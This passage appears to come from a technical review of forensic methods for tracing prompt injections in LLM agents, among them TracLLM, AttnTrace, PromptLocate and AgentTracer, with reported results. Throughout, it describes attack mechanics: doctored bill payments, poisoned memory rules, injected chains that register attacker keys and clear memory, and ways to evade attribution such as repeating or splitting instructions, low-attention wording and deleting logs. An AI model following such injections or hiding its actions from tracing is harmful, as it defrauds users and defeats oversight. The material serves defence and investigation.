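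An investigator can calculate the probability of the exact payment call that was recorded, without waiting for the model to make it again. Before an LLM generates a token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Anyone who can see these probabilities can feed the model the context followed by the recorded call, look up the probability of each token in the call and multiply them. This takes one pass through the model.

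### Leaving out one passage

The simplest measure is the leave-one-out score:

score of passage *i* = log *p*(output | all passages) − log *p*(output | all passages except *i*)

A high score means the output becomes much less likely without the passage. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses plain probabilities instead of logarithms, which makes a small example easier to follow.

If the bill contains one malicious instruction, the chance of the bad payment might be 0.90 with it and 0.05 without it. The drop of 0.85 makes the instruction easy to find. If the context contains two copies of the instruction, the chance might be 0.05 with neither, 0.90 with either one alone and 0.92 with both. Removing one copy leaves the other in place, so the chance falls only from 0.92 to 0.90. Each copy therefore gets a score of 0.02 and looks harmless, although together they caused nearly all of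 the risk. Using the difference in log probabilities doesn't help, since each score is then about 0.022.

Attackers can repeat an instruction on purpose, but repetition can also happen by accident, for example when an email thread quotes the same message several times.

Another simple method is to give the model one passage at a time and measure how likely it is to produce the output. This finds both copies of a duplicated passage, but it fails when two passages cause the output only in combination. For example, one planted text might describe an account as the electricity company's new one, while another tells the agent to use the new account. Neither text alone would make the agent pay into that account.

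### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint result among the players who contributed to it. For context attribution, the players are the passages. Imagine adding them to an empty context one by one and noting how much each raises the chance of the output when it arrives. A passage's Shapley value is its average increase over every possible order. If there are *n* passages and *v*(*R*) is the chance of the output with only the passages in the set *R*, then

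Shapley value of *i* = Σ [|*R*|! (*n* − |*R*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*R* and *i*) − *v*(*R*)],

where the sum runs over every set *R* that does not contain *i*. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the passages in *R* come before *i*.

Two copies can be added in only two orders. If A comes first, it raises the chance by 0.85, from 0.05 to 0.90. If it comes second, it raises the chance by 0.02. Its Shapley value is therefore (0.85 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.435, and B gets the same. The two values add up to 0.87, the whole rise from 0.05 to 0.92. The remaining 0.05 comes from the rest of the context or from the model itself.

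The table compares the three measures for this case and for two passages that work only together. In the second case, the chance is 0.90 with both passages and 0.05 otherwise.

| Case | Chance with one passage alone | Leave-one-out score of each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies, either of which is enough | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.435 |
| Two passages that work only together | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.425 |

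Only the Shapley value is high in both cases, but computing it exactly requires running the model on every subset of the passages. Twenty passages have more than a million subsets, and an agent's context can contain hundreds of passages. Researchers therefore estimate the value from a random sample of orderings of the passages, but even this is slow for a long context, since each ordering requires a run of the model for each passage.

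### TracLLM: scoring groups first

TracLLM reduces the number of runs by scoring groups of passages before single ones. The user chooses how many passages to report, five by default. TracLLM then divides the context into eight groups, scores them and keeps the five with the highest scores. It halves each remaining group and repeats until every group is a single passage. For 200 passages this takes about six rounds, with at most ten groups in each.

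The search runs separately with each of the three measures, and each passage's final score is its highest. For the Shapley value, Wang and colleagues average only the largest 20% of the increases, because a passage that has an effect only in combination with another adds nothing in the orders where it is added before the other.

To test this, they inserted a malicious instruction at five random places in each document. The documents came from three collections, with average document lengths of about 10,600 to 18,400 words. The instruction told Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, to give a particular wrong answer to a question. They split each document into 100-word passages, and TracLLM reported five of them. Of the reported passages, 94% to 98% contained part of the instruction (precision). TracLLM found 77% to 84% of all such passages (recall). It could not find them all because some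 copies of the instruction ran across two passages, which brought the average number of malicious passages to about six.

With leave-one-out, only 17% to 21% of the reported passages were malicious, as expected from the example of the two copies. The Shapley value with 20 sampled orders was about as accurate as TracLLM but slower. On a server with four large graphics processors, it took 28 to 71 minutes per answer, while TracLLM took 6 to 11 minutes.

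Real attackers may plant only one copy. In that case, TracLLM still found 93% of the malicious passages, but only 24% of the passages it reported were malicious. It always reports as many passages as the user requests, so most of them must be benign when there is only one attack. It would report five passages even for a session with no attack. Someone still has to read the ranked passages to determine which, if any, are malicious.

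The best evidence that these passages caused the wrong answers comes from removing them. In a test with three copies, deleting the five passages TracLLM had reported reduced the attack's success rate from between 77% and 96% to at most 3%.

The task was fairly easy, though, because the planted instruction contained the wrong answer word for word. On one collection, simply ranking passages by their similarity to the model's answer had a precision of 72%, compared with 94% for TracLLM. An injected text that states only a goal, like those Greshake and colleagues described, may have little in common with the tool calls it leads to.

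Wang and colleagues also asked a stronger model, GPT-4o, to name the passages behind an answer. This took little time but was less accurate, with a precision of 63% to 83%. Because the tracing model also reads the planted text, an attacker can add an instruction not to cite it, which lowered precision to between 44% and 57%.

### AttnTrace: using the model's attention

When an LLM processes a token, it computes attention weights, which control how much information it takes from each earlier token. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses these weights to score passages. This is much faster than measuring how the output changes, because one pass through the model gives weights for the whole context.

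The obvious method is to average the attention weights between all the tokens in a passage and all the tokens in the output. On the same documents as before, this had a precision of 72% to 81%. Wang and colleagues gave two reasons why it wasn't higher. Most of a passage's attention goes to a few tokens, often full stops, and averaging over the others dilutes it. When there are several malicious passages, attention is also divided among them. In the extreme case, where *m* tokens look identical to the model, none of them can receive more than 1/*m* of the attention. Leave-one-out has a similar problem with copies.

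AttnTrace scores each passage by the average attention on its five most-attended tokens. It does this within 30 random samples, each containing 40% of the passages, and averages the results. Each sample contains fewer malicious passages than the full context, so attention is split among fewer of them.

This raised precision to 96–99%, with recall of 78–85%, and took 19–44 seconds per answer. AttnTrace also did better than TracLLM when the planted texts contained false facts instead of instructions. It found 89–96% of those texts, while TracLLM found 79–89%. This result is relevant to cases like the doctored account number, where the planted text is a false fact.

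Deleting the reported passages again stopped nearly all of the attacks, which is good evidence that the attention weights identified the text that caused them. The weights alone don't establish cause and effect, because a model can take information from a passage without that information changing the output.

### A test on poisoned memory

Wang and colleagues also tested AttnTrace on a healthcare agent with a memory of past cases. They placed three malicious entries in the memory. When a user's query contained a trigger phrase, the agent retrieved 50 entries, and the malicious ones led it to take an action the attacker wanted. The researchers created the trigger phrases in five ways.

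AttnTrace found 94% to 100% of the malicious entries. Its precision was 56% to 60%, and the highest possible was 60% because it reported five entries and there were only three malicious ones. The attack succeeded 76% to 93% of the time before the researchers removed the reported entries and 2% to 7% afterwards. TracLLM did about as well in the same test.

These results are encouraging for investigators, since Xie and colleagues found that injection detectors miss most malicious text in an agent's memory. But the test used ready-made entries from a known attack. A real agent may store a stranger's instruction in its own words, mixed with useful notes, which the test did not cover. Finding the entry also doesn't show which earlier document it came from.

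### When the model is closed

TracLLM's usual scores require the model's probabilities, and AttnTrace requires its attention weights. Providers of closed models usually withhold the attention weights and some or all of the probabilities, but both methods have a substitute for the missing data.

TracLLM can compare the text of the model's new answers with the recorded output instead of measuring the probability of the recorded output. With GPT-4o-mini, this worked about as well as the normal method did with open models. AttnTrace can trace a closed model's answer by using a different model. Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B the context and the closed model's answer, then used Llama's attention weights. For answers from GPT-5, this found 92% of the malicious passages. Removing the reported passages reduced the attack's success rate against GPT-5 from 60% to zero.

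The stand-in's weights describe how Llama would connect the text to the answer, which may differ from what happened in GPT-5. The two probably agree when a planted instruction contains the answer, but are more likely to differ when a strong model has followed a subtle hint that a small one would miss. An investigator with only a stand-in's ranking should confirm it by rerunning the original model without the passages.

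In one case, the researchers used a research paper from the internet that already contained a hidden instruction to review it favourably, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a review that strongly recommended acceptance. Using Llama as a stand-in for GPT-4o-mini, AttnTrace processed the paper's 18,350 words in 36 seconds and ranked the passage containing the instruction first.

### PromptLocate: looking for the injection itself

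An investigator may have a suspicious document but no record of what the agent did with it. *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) searches for injected text without using the agent's output or model.

PromptLocate first splits the document into segments wherever two neighbouring words have very different meanings, as measured by a language model's embeddings. It then finds the shortest run of opening segments that a detector flags. The last segment in this run probably contains an injected instruction, so PromptLocate removes it and repeats the search until the detector flags nothing. The detector is a small model instructed to repeat a secret key. If it fails to do so, something in the text has probably overridden that instruction.

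An injection may also include material for the model to work on, which contains no instruction and which the detector tends to miss. PromptLocate looks for this after each instruction, by testing whether a candidate stretch of text makes the text after it harder to predict:

inconsistency = log *p*(later text | task and earlier clean text) − log *p*(later text | task, earlier clean text and candidate)

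A positive value suggests that the candidate doesn't belong in the document.

In AgentDojo's banking tasks, PromptLocate found 96% of the injected words, and 98% of the words it marked were part of the injection. Removing the marked text cut the attack's success rate from 65% to zero. In the environment based on the chat program Slack, PromptLocate found only 73% of the injected words, but removing the text it marked still cut the success rate from 92% to 5%. All of these tests used the same style of attack. In the main tests, PromptLocate took an average of about 11 seconds to run on a modest graphics processor.

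In a test closer to an investigation, Jia and colleagues took 30 products with seven genuine reviews each and added three malicious reviews to each product, splitting the injected instruction among the three. PromptLocate missed 2% or 4% of the malicious reviews, depending on the attack, and wrongly marked at most 1% of the genuine ones. When they applied the same detector to each review separately, it missed 32% or 64%, so searching growing groups of text was essential. A website can usually link each review to an account, so an investigator could then examine the accounts that posted the malicious reviews.

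PromptLocate does much worse on long documents. *AttnTrace* reports that on documents averaging about 11,000 words, 93% of the tokens PromptLocate marked as injected were clean. The paper suggests that the cause may be PromptLocate's detector, which had not seen such long texts in training. *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that the standard version of this detector almost never flagged clean short texts but flagged every clean text in two collections of long ones.

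Running attribution first reduces this problem. In the AttnTrace experiments, giving the standard detector only the three highest-ranked passages cut its false alarm rate on long documents from 100% to 6%. It also made the detector miss up to 21% of the successful attacks, depending on the attack type.

Another limit of PromptLocate, which better detectors would not remove, is that it marks text that looks like an injection whether or not the agent obeyed it. If an agent sends a payment to a doctored account number, and its context also contains an injection that it ignored, PromptLocate may mark the injection and miss the account number, which contains no instruction. The investigator would then blame the wrong text for the payment.

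### AgentWatcher: checking an action as it happens

*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou et al., 2026) combines attribution with a check for malicious instructions and applies both to an agent's next action. It first finds the ten-token stretch of context that receives the most attention from the proposed tool call. It keeps this stretch with the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after it, then repeats the search until it has three excerpts. Building each excerpt around a high-attention stretch avoids fixed boundaries that might cut an instruction in half.

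A second model reads the excerpts together with the user's task, the proposed action and a list of rules about what counts as an injection. It gives a short reason for its decision and quotes any instruction it flags as malicious. On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the method reduced the attack success rate from 22% to 1% or less. The share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 73% to 71%.

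These figures measure how well AgentWatcher stops attacks, but it isn't clear how much the attribution contributes. When Wang and colleagues gave the second model the whole context, without attribution, attacks on AgentDojo also succeeded no more than 1% of the time. Attribution helped more on some longer texts. In a code-writing test, for example, one type of attack succeeded 10% of the time without it and 3% with it. The researchers did not report how often the excerpts contained the text that caused an action.

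A check takes about eight seconds, so the paper suggests running it only before risky actions. For long sessions, it also suggests limiting attribution to the most recent material. That limit saves time but could miss an instruction that entered the context earlier, and an investigator working after the event has no reason to accept that risk.

AgentWatcher can also report an injection that did not cause the action it is checking. In an example from the paper, a user asks an agent to find and pay an electricity bill, and the context contains a planted instruction to send money elsewhere. The second model correctly reports the injection, but the action it was checking was a harmless request for a date. Its instructions require it to report any injection it finds, even if the agent is behaving properly. This makes sense for a warning system, but in an investigation the report would show only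 that a malicious instruction was present. The investigator would still have to test whether it caused the agent's action.

### Reruns and attackers who know the method

All of these methods depend on logged text. If the log is missing a tool description or a memory entry, they will divide responsibility for the agent's action among the pieces of text that remain.

An investigator who can't see the model's probabilities and has no stand-in model can estimate the chance of an action by rerunning the agent. This is practical when the effect is large. If removing a passage lowers the chance of the payment from 0.90 to 0.05, ten runs with the passage and ten without will almost always make the difference obvious. If the chance only changes from 0.92 to 0.90, it would take about 1,600 runs of each kind for the difference to reach twice its standard error. The inconclusive leave-one-out test by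 Yun and colleagues used only two runs of each kind.

An attacker who knows about attribution can try to avoid it by repeating the instruction, which is enough to defeat leave-one-out. The copies might also fill up TracLLM's list of five passages, but Wang and colleagues found that they could remove those five and run TracLLM again, repeating this until the output changed. With ten copies, this took two runs on average and found 80% of the malicious passages.

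Splitting an instruction into pieces hides it less well from the newer tracing methods. In tests with four fragments scattered through a document, AttnTrace found 77% to 87% of the malicious passages when it could report five passages, and 88% to 98% when it could report ten. Another test used an automated search for wording that would make the model obey while drawing little of its attention. The attack still succeeded at least 94% of the time, but AttnTrace found the malicious text in every successful case. The planted text needed far more attention to work than clean text normally receives.

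Wang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this. They prove that TracLLM must find the malicious passages if the output appears exactly when all of them are present, or exactly when at least one is. The proof also requires exact Shapley values and a list long enough to hold all the malicious passages. Real agents don't follow either pattern exactly, and in the example with two copies, the agent sometimes makes the payment when neither is present. Still, it seems right that a passage with a strong effect on the output is hard to hide from a method that measures that effect.

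The experimental evidence is limited, despite the number of papers. The search for low-attention wording covered 50 questions and one small model, and could change only 20 tokens of the planted text. Nasr and colleagues showed that published defences can do badly when other people attack them with more effort. Jinyuan Jia of Pennsylvania State University co-authored all five of these papers, so even the tests of one method by the developers of another are not fully independent.

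### Influential text and malicious text

A genuine electricity bill determines the payment just as a doctored one does. If the investigator removes it, the agent no longer has the company's account number and almost certainly won't make the same payment. The genuine bill would therefore correctly get a very high leave-one-out score and Shapley value. These scores measure how much a passage influenced the action, but not whether it should have.

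TracLLM and AttnTrace can also leave out the most important influence, because they keep the user's request fixed and score only the other material. If the user had typed the thief's account number into the request by mistake, the request would not appear in the ranking. An investigator should check the request separately or score it as another passage.

Passage size matters here too, because a bill is so short that a 100-word passage could contain both the company's real account number and the added instruction. In one AttnTrace test, splitting the text into sentences raised precision from 69% to 91% but lowered recall from 93% to 69%. With a bill, the investigator can instead edit the text by hand. If they delete only the added instruction and the agent then pays the company, the instruction diverted the money. Deleting the whole bill could not show this, because the agent would then have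 no account to pay.

AgentWatcher's rules are meant to define malice, and the electricity bill is a hard case for them. One rule classifies an instruction to send money to some account as an injection, but another classifies anything from the source the user named as harmless. The user named the bill file, which contains the malicious instruction, so the two rules conflict. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless instructions can be inherently difficult to distinguish from malicious ones.

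If the fraudster only replaced the account number, there is no instruction to judge. Attribution may lead the investigator to the right line of the bill, but the number there will look like any other account number. To find out that it is wrong, the investigator has to compare it with something outside the agent's context, such as last month's bill or the electricity company's records.

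## Reconstructing the full chain of malicious tool calls

The doctored electricity bill led to a single bad payment, but one injected instruction can also cause several tool calls. In Yao and colleagues' main example for their tracing method, AgentTracer, a user asks an agent to download a software release from a company's website and upload it to a GitHub repository. Between the steps of this task, a malicious instruction on the release page causes the agent to register an attacker's access key, read the received emails, verify a GitHub account and clear its working memory.

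An investigator who has noticed only the call that cleared the memory still has to find the other three, which have little in common that a search could match. The calls that read the emails and cleared the memory have no arguments to compare with the page's text or with other calls. Neighbouring calls in the log may belong to the user's task instead.

Passage-level scores solve only part of this problem, because the investigator still has to work out which calls belong to the attack. The scores might link the cleared memory to the release page, but that page could score just as highly for the legitimate upload, since the agent also got the release from it.

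### Following dependencies and influence

*AgentArmor* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats the agent's log like a computer program. It builds one graph of the order of the steps and which earlier results led to each call, a second of where data went, and a third that combines the two. It has to infer some of these links because the log doesn't record them all. It then checks the combined graph against security rules before each tool call. On AgentDojo, this reduced the attack success rate to 3% and lowered the share of completed tasks by about one percentage point.

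*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents Agent-BOM, which is designed for audits after the event and adds the agent's lasting parts, such as its tools, prompts and long-term memory, to the graph. An audit starts from something suspicious, traces it back to its source and forward to its effects, and checks the whole path against a rule. In one test, an attacker got OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, to save a deletion command in its memory as a maintenance rule. The agent later retrieved the command and deleted its workspace. Agent-BOM linked the deletion to the memory entry and the entry to the original message.

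Li and colleagues showed this on four staged attacks and gave no accuracy rate. They had to add code to OpenClaw to record how it assembled each prompt, because it doesn't normally save that information. They acknowledge that the graph will be incomplete if an agent keeps only coarse logs.

NeuroTaint, from Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, adapts taint tracking, a standard security technique that marks untrusted data and follows it through a program. For each sensitive call, NeuroTaint checks whether text from an untrusted source reappears in the arguments, either word for word, in part or in paraphrase. To find partial copies, it looks for the longest sequence that both texts contain in the same order, allowing gaps:

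overlap = (length of that sequence) / (length of the shorter text)

An overlap of 0.15 or more normally counts as a match. If NeuroTaint finds no match of any kind, it uses a second model to predict whether the agent would have made the same call if the untrusted text had been replaced with neutral text. This could catch a call with no arguments, but NeuroTaint doesn't rerun the agent to test the prediction.

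Cai, Wen and Tang tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios. In half of them, untrusted material was meant to influence a sensitive call. NeuroTaint detected 187 of those 200 and raised 16 false alarms in the other 200. In most of the cases it missed, the agent had paraphrased the material several times. NeuroTaint links each call to a source, but it isn't designed to identify which calls form one attack.

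### Comparing actions with what the user allowed

Dependencies show what led to a call but not whether the user wanted it. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) addresses this with AuthGraph, which builds a second graph of what the agent should do. A planning model receives only the user's request and the list of tools, then outputs the expected calls and where each important argument may come from. It never receives web pages or emails, so hostile text in them can't influence the plan.

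In the AuthGraph paper's example, the user wants a flight and a hotel, and a hotel listing contains a fake flight code. Booking a flight is part of the plan, but the code has to come from the flight search, so AuthGraph detects the substitution. With GPT-4o as the agent, AuthGraph reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 40% to 1%, and the agent still completed 76% of its tasks.

AuthGraph doesn't cover attacks that alter the source the agent was supposed to use, such as the doctored electricity bill. It also excludes requests like "do what the email says".

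*ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this kind of task. In its example, a user asks an agent to pay the latest electricity bill, and a hidden note on the bill adds a second payment as a service charge. ARGUS labels each passage the agent reads as benign or anomalous. If an action that changes something appears to be based on an anomalous passage, ARGUS checks whether the benign passages alone would justify it. It also checks that the action stays within the user's task. On 320 attacks of this sort, ARGUS reduced the attack success rate from 28.8% to 3.8%. Without the labeling step, the rate was 25.0%.

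ARGUS checks whether the evidence supports an action. It does not change the context, although Yao and colleagues count it among the methods that remove or replace part of the context to see whether the action still occurs. If a genuine passage and a hostile one both support the same payment, ARGUS allows it. This is reasonable for a defence, but an investigator would not learn which passage the agent had followed.

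### AgentTracer on the release task

AgentTracer combines a graph of the agent's decisions with a description of what the user authorised. It assumes that the user's task and the attacker's task each produce a separate series of calls, and that the calls within a series are connected even if they share no data. The agent's reasoning should show this connection, because it often includes the reason for the next call.

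The investigator gives AgentTracer the suspicious event, here the cleared memory. AgentTracer searches the log for matching tool calls, starting with the most recent. For each match, it goes back to the nearest earlier user request and keeps only the part of the log in between. For the release task, this leaves the request, the download, the upload, the four malicious calls and the reasoning that went with them. AgentTracer also drops failed calls, since they had no effect.

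A language model then reads each piece of reasoning and extracts the decision in it as three items:

decision = (what it was based on, the operation, what it was expected to produce)

AgentTracer matches each decision to a successful call and turns it into a link in a graph. The graph starts from the user's request, and its other points are the things that calls retrieved, created or changed. The download links the request to the release page. If the reasoning before the key registration refers to the page, AgentTracer links the page to the new key. If later reasoning refers to the key, AgentTracer links the key to the next call. Two calls can therefore be connected even if they share no arguments.

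The graph doesn't yet separate the attacker's calls from the user's. To do that, AgentTracer divides the request into steps and assigns each to one of 11 types of operation, such as reading, deleting or sending something. A prepared knowledge base lists what each type may reasonably involve. Sending a file, for example, can require finding and reading it first, and if the file is missing, the agent may search an authorised folder or ask the user. The release request would therefore authorise a download, an upload to the named repository and some supporting steps.

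AgentTracer tests every call against these authorised steps in three ways:

- **Action:** is the operation either the step itself or a permitted supporting one?
- **Target:** is it acting on something within the authorised scope?
- **Constraint:** does it respect any conditions, such as an amount or a required confirmation?

A call matches a step if it violates none of the three, and a call is acceptable if it matches at least one step. An upload to a different repository would fail on the target. Registering a new key should fail on the action, because it changes who has access and nothing in the request requires that.

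Finally, AgentTracer starts at the cleared memory and follows the unacceptable links backward until there are no more. If the path ends at material that a tool brought in from outside, AgentTracer reports an injection. For the release task, it would name the page as the injection source, give the injection point and list the calls along the path as the attack chain. If the path ends anywhere else, it doesn't report an injection, because the agent may have made a mistake.

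The design of this last step leads to two weaknesses. First, AgentTracer recovers all four calls only if the reasoning connects each one to the previous one. If the agent had gone back to the release page before every call, the path from the cleared memory would lead straight to the page and miss the key. Second, unlike Agent-BOM, which also traces forward, AgentTracer traces only backward, so an investigator who noticed the new key first would find the page but not the later calls.

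### How well it reconstructs attacks

Yao and colleagues used two benchmarks, AgentDyn and InjecAgent, to produce logs of attacks on agents. They kept only the logs of successful attacks, 356 from AgentDyn and 936 from InjecAgent, and marked the correct answers by hand. They mixed 300 logs from each into five months of ordinary logs from Codex, with 1,800 user requests and 9,000 tool calls.

Injection-point accuracy is the share of attacks for which AgentTracer named exactly the right line of the log. Two other measures describe the reconstructed chain. If *R* is the set of calls in the reconstruction and *M* is the set of calls that the attack really caused, then

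path coverage = (number of calls in both *R* and *M*) / (number in *M*)

path precision = (number of calls in both *R* and *M*) / (number in *R*)

Suppose a reconstruction of the release attack contained the key registration, the cleared memory and the legitimate upload. Its coverage would be 50%, because it included two of the four malicious calls. Its precision would be 67%, because two of its three calls were malicious.

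| Source of the attack logs | Attacks detected | Injection-point accuracy | Path coverage | Path precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn (300 logs) | 98.67% | 93.33% | 89.24% | 91.11% |
| InjecAgent (300 logs) | 96.00% | 95.00% | 91.25% | 96.00% |
| Average | 97.34% | 94.17% | 90.25% | 93.56% |

These are good results, but the 9,000 ordinary calls probably made the task only slightly harder, because AgentTracer is given the event to look for and cutting the log removes nearly everything else. In a separate test on 100 attacks, Yao and colleagues replaced the cutting steps with a model that analysed the whole history. Injection-point accuracy fell only from 91% to 89%, though the analysis took 31% longer and used 51% more tokens. Separating the malicious calls from the legitimate ones made for the same request is harder.

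The other parts of AgentTracer matter much more. On the same 100 attacks, linking the calls in time order, without using the agent's decisions, lowered injection-point accuracy to 74% and path coverage from 90% to 59%. When a language model judged each call directly, without the structured description of what the user had authorised, accuracy fell to 64% and coverage to 57%.

### The comparison with other methods

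Yao and colleagues also compared AgentTracer with seven alternatives on 100 attacks, which averaged four malicious calls each. Two of the alternatives were general-purpose agents, Codex and OpenClaw, which read the logs and traced the attacks themselves. Every method that needed a language model used DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Method | Attacks detected | Injection-point accuracy | Path coverage | Path precision |
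|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 93% | 70% | 46% | 51% |
| OpenClaw | 89% | 69% | 45% | 50% |
| Agent-BOM | 52% | 43% | 51% | 46% |
| NeuroTaint | 98% | 40% | 48% | 91% |
| AuthGraph | 100% | 68% | 88% | 75% |
| AgentArmor | 99% | 76% | 94% | 54% |
| ARGUS | 95% | 70% | 80% | 67% |
| AgentTracer | 98% | 94% | 88% | 93% |

AgentArmor found more of the malicious calls than AgentTracer did, but nearly half of the calls it reported were legitimate. Its result doesn't support Yao and colleagues' argument that graphs of explicit dependencies produce incomplete chains, because calls such as clearing the memory have no arguments to follow. AuthGraph found about the same share of the malicious calls as AgentTracer. So AgentTracer's main advantages are that it includes fewer legitimate calls and more often finds where the attack entered. NeuroTaint included few legitimate calls but missed about half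 of the malicious ones.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other methods. AgentArmor, AuthGraph and ARGUS were built to block attacks while an agent runs, which doesn't require a complete chain. Yao and colleagues reimplemented some of the methods from published descriptions because no complete code was available. Agent-BOM may have done badly because ordinary logs lack the extra records it relies on. The 18-percentage-point lead over AgentArmor in injection-point accuracy is too large to be chance on 100 attacks, but some of it could come from differences in how well each method was adapted to the task.

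The results for Codex and OpenClaw may also soon be out of date. A model that finds the right line in raw logs 70% of the time without any special method is already useful, and a stronger model might do considerably better.

### False alarms and mistaken accusations

Yao and colleagues also tested how often AgentTracer flags legitimate behaviour. In 100 logs without any injection, it flagged 38 of 394 links. The researchers reviewed these manually and excluded 25 that they judged to be real departures from the user's request. That left 13 false alarms among 369 links, or 3.52%.

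This is a fair measure of how well AgentTracer recognises unauthorised behaviour. But an investigator would see all 38 flags, nearly 10% of the links, in logs that contained no attack. Agents evidently depart from their instructions fairly often even when they are not attacked.

Yao and colleagues expect few of these flags to lead to a false report, because AgentTracer reports an injection only if the path leads back to outside material. But they didn't run that check on the clean logs, so AgentTracer's rate of false reports is unknown. The rule also seems too broad. If an agent misread a harmless web page and deleted the wrong file as a result, the path would lead back to the page, and AgentTracer would report an injection.

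The attacks in the test may also have been easier to recognise than those an investigator would meet today. *AgentDyn* (2026) acknowledges that its attacks are relatively weak against the latest frontier models. An attack that works on a current model may have to stay closer to the user's task, which would make its tool calls harder to tell from legitimate ones.

Yao and colleagues discuss a request to pay the electricity bill in a named file, where the file may supply the payee and the amount but no new tasks. If a fraudster has replaced the account number in the file, the payment is still an authorised action, and its payee still comes from an authorised source. The payment would probably pass all three tests, and AgentTracer would then find nothing to trace.

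### Someone has to notice first

AgentTracer needs a suspicious event to start from, and many attacks may not provide one. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that plant a false rule in an agent's memory and take effect in a later session. In one example, an imported note leads the agent to save a rule about who should receive reimbursements. After the note is removed, the user asks for a routine expense summary, and the agent writes a complete one with the wrong recipient.

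The researchers tested four combinations of agent and model on 288 cases. In indirect attacks where the agent had saved the rule, it then followed the rule in 59% to 76% of runs, depending on the combination. In an average of 55.71% of eligible runs, the agent made the attacker's choice, completed the user's task and showed no abnormal behaviour.

An anomaly here means behaviour such as looping or self-contradiction, so a person could still have caught the error by checking the recipient against the expense record. But an alarm that looks for erratic behaviour would have missed these attacks, and nobody would have had a reason to start AgentTracer.

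### Missing reasoning and altered logs

AgentTracer builds its graph from the agent's written reasoning, which providers often withhold or summarise. Yao and colleagues didn't test AgentTracer on summarised reasoning. Some agents also produce no reasoning before a tool call, as Wang, Liu and colleagues note in the AgentArmor paper.

They point to the test that linked calls in time order, where accuracy fell to 74%, as a sign of what to expect without reasoning. That test replaced only the graph, so an agent with no recorded reasoning could be even harder to trace. Recorded reasoning can also be unhelpful. In the password change that Jia and colleagues described, for example, the first half of the reasoning would have done little to help AgentTracer connect the change to the text that caused it.

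Injected text could also mislead the tracing. Wang, Li and Tian criticise AgentArmor because the model that builds its graph reads that text and may be manipulated by it. The same objection applies to part of AgentTracer, since its model reads reasoning that the attacker has influenced. AgentTracer's description of what the user authorised is better protected, because it comes mainly from the request and the knowledge base.

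When logs lack detail, the application's source code can help. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) presents Origin, a tool that finds the line of code through which malicious data entered. In one case, a research assistant had used a poisoned document. Its log showed that the problem lay in the document store, but the data could have entered at any of 1,518 places in the code. Origin traces how data can flow through the code and groups functions by what they do, so the analyst can search for those that read stored documents.

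Cai, Kim and Liu studied eight incidents in five applications, and an analyst using Origin found the right line of code in all of them. A developer then knows where to add logging, but can identify the poisoned document only if the application had already logged what it read at that line. Origin works only for applications whose code fixes the order of the steps, so it doesn't cover agents like OpenClaw, in which the model decides what to do next.

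Yao and colleagues assume that the attacker can't alter the logs, as do Li and colleagues for Agent-BOM. This assumption is reasonable if the logs are on a separate server, but less safe for an assistant like OpenClaw, which can run commands on the same computer that stores its transcripts. If a hijacked agent deleted the log entry that recorded the release page, AgentTracer could no longer identify the right injection point.

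### Attacks outside the log of tool calls

AgentTracer covers only attacks that lead to tool calls. EchoLeak sent data out through Copilot's answer, so AgentTracer would have no malicious call to start tracing from. AgentTracer also can't follow what happens inside a program that the agent runs. If a malicious script changes files or contacts a server, the agent's log may contain only the call that started the script. Yao and colleagues suggest combining AgentTracer with existing tools that trace activity in the operating system.

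AgentTracer would probably also miss injections through poisoned tool descriptions. It reports an injection only if the path ends at material from a tool result. Tool descriptions enter the context before any call, so AgentTracer would probably classify the resulting behaviour as the agent's own error.

AgentTracer could fail in a similar way within one conversation because of how it cuts the log. If the agent read a hostile page while answering one request and acted on it during the next, the cut would fall between the two events. The page would still be in the agent's context but not in the part of the log that AgentTracer examines.

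### Tracing across sessions

Attacks that go through memory are harder to trace because the hostile text and the harmful call are in different sessions. Yao and colleagues propose an extension to AgentTracer for this case. If the path ends at a memory entry or another stored item, AgentTracer searches the older logs for the call that created or changed it, builds a second graph for the session containing that call, and joins the two graphs at the stored item.

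They tried this on 45 cases reproduced from the study of stored injections by Xie and colleagues, and found the right injection point more than 85% of the time. They call the experiment exploratory and leave it out of their main results. With so few cases, the true rate is uncertain. If AgentTracer was right in 39 of them, for example, it could be from about 74% to 94%.

Cai, Kim and Liu linked two sessions in a similar way when they investigated Quivr, a chat assistant. An attacker's message had poisoned Quivr's memory, and the harm occurred in another user's chat. Origin produced one path through the code for each chat. Both paths used the same table of stored messages, so the text could have passed from one chat to the other through that table.

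Both approaches need a record of how the stored item was created, and an attack like MemoryTrap wouldn't leave one in the agent's log. NeuroTaint avoids some of this searching by saving a label with each memory entry as the agent writes it, but only if someone installed NeuroTaint before the attack.

The delayed version of the bill fraud would be hard to trace even with complete logs. In that version, the agent saved the thief's account number as a note and used it a month later to pay a genuine bill. The investigator could find the note, and then the session in which the agent read the doctored file. But AgentTracer looks for the older session only after it has found an unauthorised call in the newer one. If it treated the note as a proper source for the account number, it would stop and report no injection.

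## When a forensic finding is supported by the evidence

An investigator can name the right document without having evidence that it was the source. If a tool such as AgentTracer identifies the electricity bill as the source and the bank disputes this, the investigator has to point to the records that connect the bill with the payment. Without those records, the tool's answer may be a guess, even if it is correct, and nobody can tell from the answer alone whether it is.

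### An audit of 64 saved actions

Yun and colleagues measured how often language models make such guesses. Their October 2026 audit uses saved runs from AgentDojo's simulated bank. They had told the agents to write a short explanation before each tool call and to list the inputs they were relying on by label, such as "in-3". Each label stood for one record, such as the result of a file read. The full logs contained a table of bindings, which are the stored links between labels and their records.

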